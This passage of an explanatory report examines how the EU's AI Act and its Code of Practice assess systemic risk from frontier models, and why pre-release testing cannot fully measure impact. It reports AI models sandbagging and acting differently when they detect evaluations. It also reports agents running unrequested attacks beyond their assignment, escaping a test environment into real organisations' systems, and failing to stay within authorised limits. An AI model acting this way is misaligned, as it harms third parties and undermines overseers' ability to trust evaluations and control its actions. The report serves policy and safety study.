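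Testers must try at least as hard as a plausible attacker would to get dangerous help from the model. The Future of Life Institute edition of the Code lists ways to do this, including giving the model tools, more computing time and further training. Testers should also have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse because it is being tested.

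Suppose the testers choose 100 hacking tasks that would each take a typical expert eight hours. The model completes 30 with simple instructions, and 42 with better tools and several attempts at each task. The second figure is more useful because a criminal would also try more than once.

The provider then models how these abilities could lead to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The Code accepts either numbers or a description, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Using a description is understandable for a new kind of attack with no track record, but it brings back the problems of risk matrices. The AI Office could not tell whether "unlikely" meant 1% or 10%.

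### Deciding whether to release the model

Next, the provider compares the model with its risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by capability, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A model reaches METR's example tier for cyber offence when it can succeed half of the time at tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

The hypothetical model's score of 42% is below that tier. But another set of 100 similar tasks could easily have given a result ten points higher or lower, and the testers may have missed a better way of using the model. The Code therefore requires a safety margin. If the provider sets the margin at ten points, it must treat the model as having reached the tier at a score of 40% or higher.

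In METR's example, reaching the tier has two main consequences. Before developing such a model, the company needs security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough. The Code requires security that can at least withstand about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an attack, though a government's intelligence service could spend far more.

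A model that reaches a tier can still be released. The provider must test whether people can get round its safeguards, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable with them in place. If it is not, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It must also improve the safeguards and assess the model again.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, suggested that talk of dangerous AI may partly be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code's approach makes more sense for cyber capability, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. But it depends heavily on how well the safeguards work, which the provider is the first to judge.

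The provider explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report must include the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It is due by the day of release, but if the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 working days later, when customers may already have been using the model for three weeks.

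### Capability and effect on society

The Code's tiers are a much better measure of a model's capabilities than of the effects it will have on a society. Two equally capable models reach the same tier even if one is available to 50 security firms and the other to 50 million customers.

The drafters' answer is partly legal, because they tie the Act's definition of systemic risk to frontier capabilities. Capability also has a practical advantage, since testers can measure it before release, when there are no customers to count. However, the Code allows providers to add other measures to a tier, and it lists the number of users among the sources of risk. For a risk outside the four specified, such as discrimination, a provider can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

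These are good reasons to use capability as a trigger for safeguards, but weaker reasons to let it dominate the decision about acceptable harm. The same hacking ability is more dangerous if thousands of hospitals run old software. The Code also lists such weaknesses as a source of risk, but a provider may know little about how hospitals maintain their computers.

### Outside evaluators

A provider that assesses its own model stands to lose money if it finds an unacceptable risk. The Code includes measures meant to limit this conflict of interest inside the company. A provider can comply, for example, by making an executive who does not also run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk. The Commission has published a legal study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities, on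 the grounds that this part of the Code most needed clarification.

Independent testing is the more important protection. Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider, which must give them adequate access, information and time. The provider must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days.

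A provider must use outside evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than one the provider has already assessed, or the provider searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Because the provider chooses the evaluator, an evaluator that hopes for more work may be reluctant to report bad news, even if its contract guarantees its independence.

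Outside testing can reveal how a system behaves beyond its assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters that block harmful cyber requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this was a simulation without the usual filters, the results do not show how often Astra would do this for customers. But a test that checked only whether the model could complete its assigned task might have missed the behaviour.

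Bringing in an outside company can also add risks. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) traces Anthropic's incidents in 2026 to a mistake in a test environment at its testing partner, Irregular. The model was meant to run in a simulation but had real internet access, and it got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). That was a reasonable precaution, but it interrupted one of the main checks on the company's judgement.

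Two companies have offered to go further than the Code requires. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside a company could see much more than those who get a finished model for a month. Their independence would depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they can publish without permission.

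### Monitoring the model and reporting incidents

After release, the provider still has to watch for misuse, collect reports from users and researchers, and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model. For its most capable models, it normally has to send the AI Office an updated report every six months.

If the model contributes to serious harm, the provider must report it by a deadline that depends on the harm.

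| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The last row could cover an applicant whom a biased hiring model wrongly rejected, but the time limit starts only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in her rejection.

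The Code requires monitoring, but its five-day limit for a first report starts only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a first report would have been due on 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. A company that watches its agents less closely therefore gets more time to report what they did.

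In November, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

### The tiers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

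The largest developers had their own risk tiers before the Code existed. OpenAI defines its tiers in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table summarises the main tiers in OpenAI's version of April 2025, Anthropic's of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Company and tier | What triggers it | What follows |
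|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route | Safeguards against misuse and theft before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model opens a new route to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft |
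| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage | A case that the risk is under control, set out in a published Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level for cyber | Enough help with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | A review of the safeguards before release, and tighter security |

The triggers depend on words such as "significant" and "severe", which each company has to turn into tests, so two companies could place the same model in different tiers. METR's example is easier to check because it specifies how often the model must succeed and how long the tasks take.

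The companies also cover different risks. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability, although the company's Mythos model later proved very good at exploiting software. The Code closes this gap for its signatories by requiring them to define tiers for all four specified risks in the framework they send to the AI Office.

### What the tiers changed in 2026

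OpenAI's cyber capability tiers affected how it handled its models. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*.

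OpenAI began to release Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The Critical level therefore changed how OpenAI developed the model and who could use its most dangerous abilities, but it did not prevent a public release. The safety of that release depends on the filters, because the underlying model still has these abilities.

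Anthropic has guarded for longer against the danger that its CB-1 threshold covers. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The CB-2 threshold was harder to apply in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it greatly improves their chances of success. Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

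These statements are compatible, because a model can help a capable team with known weapons without helping it invent a new one. But the distinction is hard to test, and few people outside Anthropic can check its judgement. If Anthropic is wrong, the model could help a team invent a new weapon, which is the more dangerous kind.

The clearest case of a provider holding back a model seems to have had little to do with capability tiers. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This was a problem of behaviour that a less capable model could also have had. The Code requires providers to include capability in their tiers, but including behaviour is optional.

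### When a company changes its own rules

A company can also rewrite its tiers or the consequences of reaching them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

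Anthropic argues, in essence, that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful companies carried on. This is a serious point about a race between developers, but it makes the commitment weakest when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will pause.

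The Code gives companies less freedom on paper. A signatory may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. But the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable, and it might argue that its model adds little to the danger a rival's model already poses. It can also revise its framework, as long as it records the reasons and gives the AI Office the full new version within five working days. Companies need some freedom to revise, since tests become outdated quickly. The AI Office can at least see what they have changed, though the public may see only a summary.

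### The Commission's powers and its first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has not had to rely on companies' cooperation. It can demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce risks, and its maximum fine is €15 million where that is more than 3% of a company's turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

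The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), whose detailed rules took effect on 10 August, lets officials ask for a model's source code and weights (the trained parameters), and for at least as much access as the provider's own staff have. Officials can also tell the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market.

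The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model for it. In judging their independence, it considers any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous year. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it by working for those providers. Members of the scientific panel can be appointed without a separate selection process. According to etailment, the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what the companies tell it.

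The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, most likely on the 24th. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers that received them, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes. The Commission's reported statements confirm the requests without giving a date.

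Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the requests went to more than 30 companies in two areas, safety and copyright, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mondaq applies the same figure to the copyright requests alone, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing those risks. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release.

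The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November it asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. They had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

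In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. No provider appears to have been fined under these rules yet, which is unsurprising after four months.

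The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The experts who chaired the drafting had asked for a whistleblower channel in July 2025. They had also wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, far more than it has. A company's staff may be the only people who know that it ran a test badly or left out a result, so giving them a safe way to report this could be more useful than sending the company more questions.

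Any case about the summer's attacks will reopen the dispute over whether the AI Act covers internal tests. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Act exempts some research and that lawyers disagree about how far it applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that view because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, not just before release. But the Code is voluntary, and a court would have to decide what the Act itself requires. If the court ruled that the Act does not cover internal tests, the Commission would have much less power over the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

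## Why systemic impact is hard to measure before it occurs

Even assessors with full access to a model can measure only part of the harm it might do. Some failures are too rare to show up in tests. Others depend on who uses the model, what they connect it to and how everyone else reacts, which assessors can't observe before release.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers hold 100,000 independent conversations with a model and get no dangerous answers. If the model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of a clean result in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

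(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 100,000 tests, the upper limit is 0.003%. If the true rate were higher than that, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

If testers find no dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations with a model, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.003%. If people have a billion conversations a day with the model (an assumed figure), that limit amounts to 30,000 dangerous answers a day, though the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to one a day, the testers would need three billion conversations without a dangerous answer. If they found a single dangerous answer in their 100,000, the limit would rise to about 47,000 a day.

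Whether 30,000 failures matter depends on what they are. A chatbot that gives 30,000 people the wrong opening hours does little damage, but when losses are heavy-tailed, one failure can do more damage than all the others combined.

### Why tests are not a random sample of use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 1,000 questions and reworded each one 100 times, they may have learned little more than they would have from 1,000 independent tests. The limit would then be closer to 0.3%, or three million failures a day.

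The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Before release there are no real ones to sample, so testers have to guess how people will use the system. If 1% of conversations are in languages the testers left out, that is ten million untested conversations a day. A failure rate of 1% in those languages would produce 100,000 dangerous answers a day, more than three times the supposed upper limit. Testing can also overestimate the failure rate, since testers who concentrate on dangerous requests will see more failures than ordinary users do.

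Failure rates measured in random conversations don't apply to attackers, who keep rewording a request until something works, then reuse it or share it. Even if a weakness would appear in only one random conversation in a million, that rarity gives little protection against someone who is looking for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. Red teams, groups of testers who act as attackers, often miss bugs, especially with limited access or resources. Their findings also depend on who is on the team and what instructions they have. A random sample of real conversations after release would solve much of this problem, but providers hold those records.

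### Small effects on many people

The slight political bias that worries Röttger and colleagues could have an effect on each user too small to detect in any practical trial. If a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation changed the mind of one user in a thousand, it would change 100,000 minds among 100 million users, which could decide a close vote.

Researchers would need about four million people with the chatbot and four million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small when opinion is evenly split. They would need fewer if they questioned the same people before and after, but probably still far more than a company would recruit before a release.

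### A biology trial with 153 novices

Testers can measure what a model knows much more easily than what people will manage to do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this gap. This laboratory study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

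The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's main result was that four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The difference was not significant, but the trial does not rule out a real one.

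The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

The most reasonable reading of the finer measures is that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group got through, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

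Models of that generation had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so an assessor who relied on those tests would have expected the models to help far more than they did. In the laboratory, the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

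The trial should not reassure us about the models of late 2026. It ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. The trial also did not test what trained biologists could do with a model's help. But it made success easier than in real life in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

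Even a precise figure for uplift would not be enough to estimate harm, which also depends on how many people try, whether they can get the materials and how quickly health authorities respond.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Simulated cyberattacks come closer to measuring impact, because the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to succeed, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms.

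AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it.

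Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways Zero Energy still differs from a well-defended company network. Most of these differences made the attack easier.

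| Feature | In the simulation | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to an attack | Easier for the model |
| Starting point | A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside | Easier |
| Password protection | A Windows feature that helps protect login details was off | Easier |
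| Software updates | The latest dated from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully updated network |
| Size and contents | Small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear |
| The model's own safeguards | Off | Easier than for an ordinary customer |
| Help for the model | No human guidance, and a limited budget | Harder |

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

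An assessor would most like to know what share of real networks are vulnerable, but can't estimate this from more runs on Zero Energy. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that one network. To estimate how many real networks are vulnerable, AISI would have to test the models on many different ones.

Active defenders can greatly change how often an AI attacker succeeds. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added AI agents that strengthened a simulated network, watched for intruders and responded to them. Attackers then succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the scenario. A model that nearly always succeeds against a network with no active defenders may do much worse against one that has them.

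High benchmark scores had already led to an argument about real danger. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated those capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The sceptics were right that benchmark scores do not measure damage, but the attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and Engadget reported in December that an AI-powered hack had disrupted some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the capability as a laboratory result, though two are far too few to estimate a rate.

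### Tests that stop measuring, or measure the wrong thing

Like the maths problems in GSM8K, AISI's shorter hacking tasks are now saturated, meaning the best models get nearly all of them right. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on computing. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they can handle.

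Other tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was long a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty checks lower models' scores while exposure during training raises them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

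A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this has become more common, and that models increasingly behave differently in evaluations than on similar tasks in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

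A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, but the error can then be large. Suppose a model acts dangerously in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see dangerous behaviour in 2% of them, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2%.

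### The model keeps changing after the test

An assessment applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. Customers may soon be using something different.

Part of the difference comes from how much computing the customer pays for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research behind AISI's simulations, compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in computing at the time of use got them further through the attacks by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. A test with a small budget therefore underestimates what a well-funded attacker could do.

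Added software can matter as much as the choice of model. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get through a cyberattack with no supporting tools, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. But adding inexpensive software erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. An assessor who used the ranking to decide which models to examine would have relied on tests without supporting tools, and few attackers would use the models that way.

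Providers also update models without renaming them. About a month after its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer version also solved a second network, a simulated industrial control system, which no model had solved before.

Customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that this could weaken a model's safeguards even when the data was harmless and the customer meant no harm. The European Commission notes that its Joint Research Centre has published a study on when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. If every modification created a new model, there would be far more models to assess, but if none did, a provider's original assessment could cover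 a model that behaves quite differently.

No one can test every combination of a model and other tools in advance. If customers can connect a model to any of 50 tools, there are 1,225 possible pairs of tools and about a million billion possible sets. Most are probably harmless, but a triage model that only advises a nurse has a different effect once a hospital links it to the system that assigns beds, and the model's provider may never hear of the link.

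Dangerous abilities also reach new users when other developers catch up. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cited AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the most advanced models by four to six months, and expected them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI cautions that past delays do not predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability. If they do, an assessment that relied on OpenAI's filters would not apply to them, because users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily.

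### How people respond

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that Britain might face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he thought this was because AI can now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long, not because it has invented new ways to attack. If he is right, the damage will depend largely on how quickly organisations repair their systems, which no test of a model can measure.

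Warnings can change the outcome they predict. If companies follow the NCSC's advice to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, many attacks will fail, and the warning may later look exaggerated. An observer who counts only successful attacks could not tell a false alarm from a useful warning.

A favourable assessment can itself increase harm. If it leads recruiters to stop rereading the CVs that a hiring model rejects, more applicants will lose a fair hearing, even though the model has not changed and the assessment of it may have been accurate.

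### Which difficulties more data would solve

Assessors often ask for more tests, which can help with some of these problems. Other problems require a different kind of evidence, or evidence that does not exist before release.

| Difficulty | More data of the same kind | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Helps: ten times as many clean tests lower the limit tenfold | Time and money |
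| Too few participants in a trial | Helps: the interval narrows | Several hundred more participants |
| Tests that differ from real use | Does not help | A sample of real conversations |
| Saturated or faulty benchmarks | Does not help | Harder or corrected tests |
| Models that recognise tests | Does not help | Tests that models cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use |
| Later tools, updates and users | Helps only for combinations that testers think of | Knowledge of what customers will build |
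| Responses by people and institutions | Helps little before release | Events that have not happened yet |

Collecting more data also takes time, and the model may be out of date by the time the data arrives. Hong and colleagues published their trial almost eight months after it began, and AISI recently estimated that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in less time than that. The result is still useful as a baseline for later trials, but if a government had waited for it before deciding about the models in the trial, many users would already have moved on to newer ones.

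### Acting too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early Royal Commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

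The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a closely related problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The evidence dilemma is about having to decide before there is enough evidence, whereas Collingridge's dilemma is mainly about losing the power to change a technology.

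The cyber results are a good reason to act early. In April one model could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, and by December two models could take over a much better defended one every time, sooner than its builders had expected. Harm may also be hard to undo. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, and the report notes that fixing a widely used model disrupts the organisations that depend on it.

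The biology trial supports the case for waiting. Experts expected the AI group to succeed about five times as often as it did, so a government that relied on their forecast could have imposed costly restrictions to prevent an effect that was probably modest. Early rules can also outlast the assumptions behind them. A 2025 law focused on written biology tests might still require companies to run them years later, taking up time that specialists could have spent on something more informative.

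Experts were too pessimistic about one danger and too optimistic about the other, so neither case settles the matter. Röttger and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on how likely or severe the risks from frontier capabilities are. Requiring proof before acting is still a decision under uncertainty, because it lets the release go ahead.

Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct. Offering a new model to a few hundred customers follows this advice because the provider can still withdraw it, which is not possible once the weights are published. Similarly, a rule that expires after two years unless legislators renew it is easier to correct than a permanent one. But a cautious release provides less evidence of systemic impact, because a few hundred selected customers will not use the model as 100 million people would.

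## Methods for estimating impact in advance

Before a model's release, assessors can only estimate its effect on society. They can break a harm into steps, extrapolate trends from test results, simulate a crisis, study past incidents or ask experts. Few of these methods have had their estimates of AI harm checked against what later happened.

### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

A risk model splits a harm into quantities that people can estimate separately. For cybercrime, a simple version is

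expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

Ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment, are one example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimated the number of gangs and attempts without AI for one type of attack. The other figures in the table are hypothetical.

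| | Without AI (5th to 95th percentile) | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs of about ten people | 10 (1 to 40) | 15 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 250 |
| Chance of success | 5% (2% to 12%) | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 ($50,000 to $800,000) | $250,000 |
| Best guesses multiplied together | $20 million | $75 million |

AI raises each of the four factors by 60% or less, but the damage nearly quadruples because the increases multiply (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3.75).

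Multiplying the factors also multiplies their uncertainties. Without AI, the four lowest figures give $75,000 and the four highest give $1.92 billion, but the factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at once. Assessors therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the four values and repeats this thousands of times. If the factors vary independently and follow a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long upper tail), 90% of the results fall between about $850,000 and $170 million. The average is $44 million, more than twice the product of the best guesses, because a few draws with many gangs and very costly attacks raise it.

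If each of AI's four effects could be about 1.7 times larger or smaller than the best guess, the estimated damage with AI ranges from $2.6 million to $790 million, with an average of $206 million. The increase is less uncertain, at between 1.25 and 11 times, because the unknown number of gangs affects the estimates both with and without AI. An assessor could therefore be fairly confident that AI makes this crime worse without knowing the damage to within a factor of 100.

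The model also shows which facts would narrow the estimate most. Without AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. If the police could establish the exact number of gangs, that ratio would fall to 45. Tests of an AI model's hacking ability are most informative about the chance of success, but knowing that chance exactly would lower the ratio only to about 150.

All this assumes that the factors are independent. If more profitable attacks attract more gangs, the two rise together and the range widens.

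### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues built nine such models, for attackers ranging from amateurs who redirect invoices to a state that steals weapons designs. They split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they estimated each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step had worked, and multiplied the results. In a five-step attack, raising each step's chance from 80% to 90% raises the whole attack's chance from 33% to 59%.

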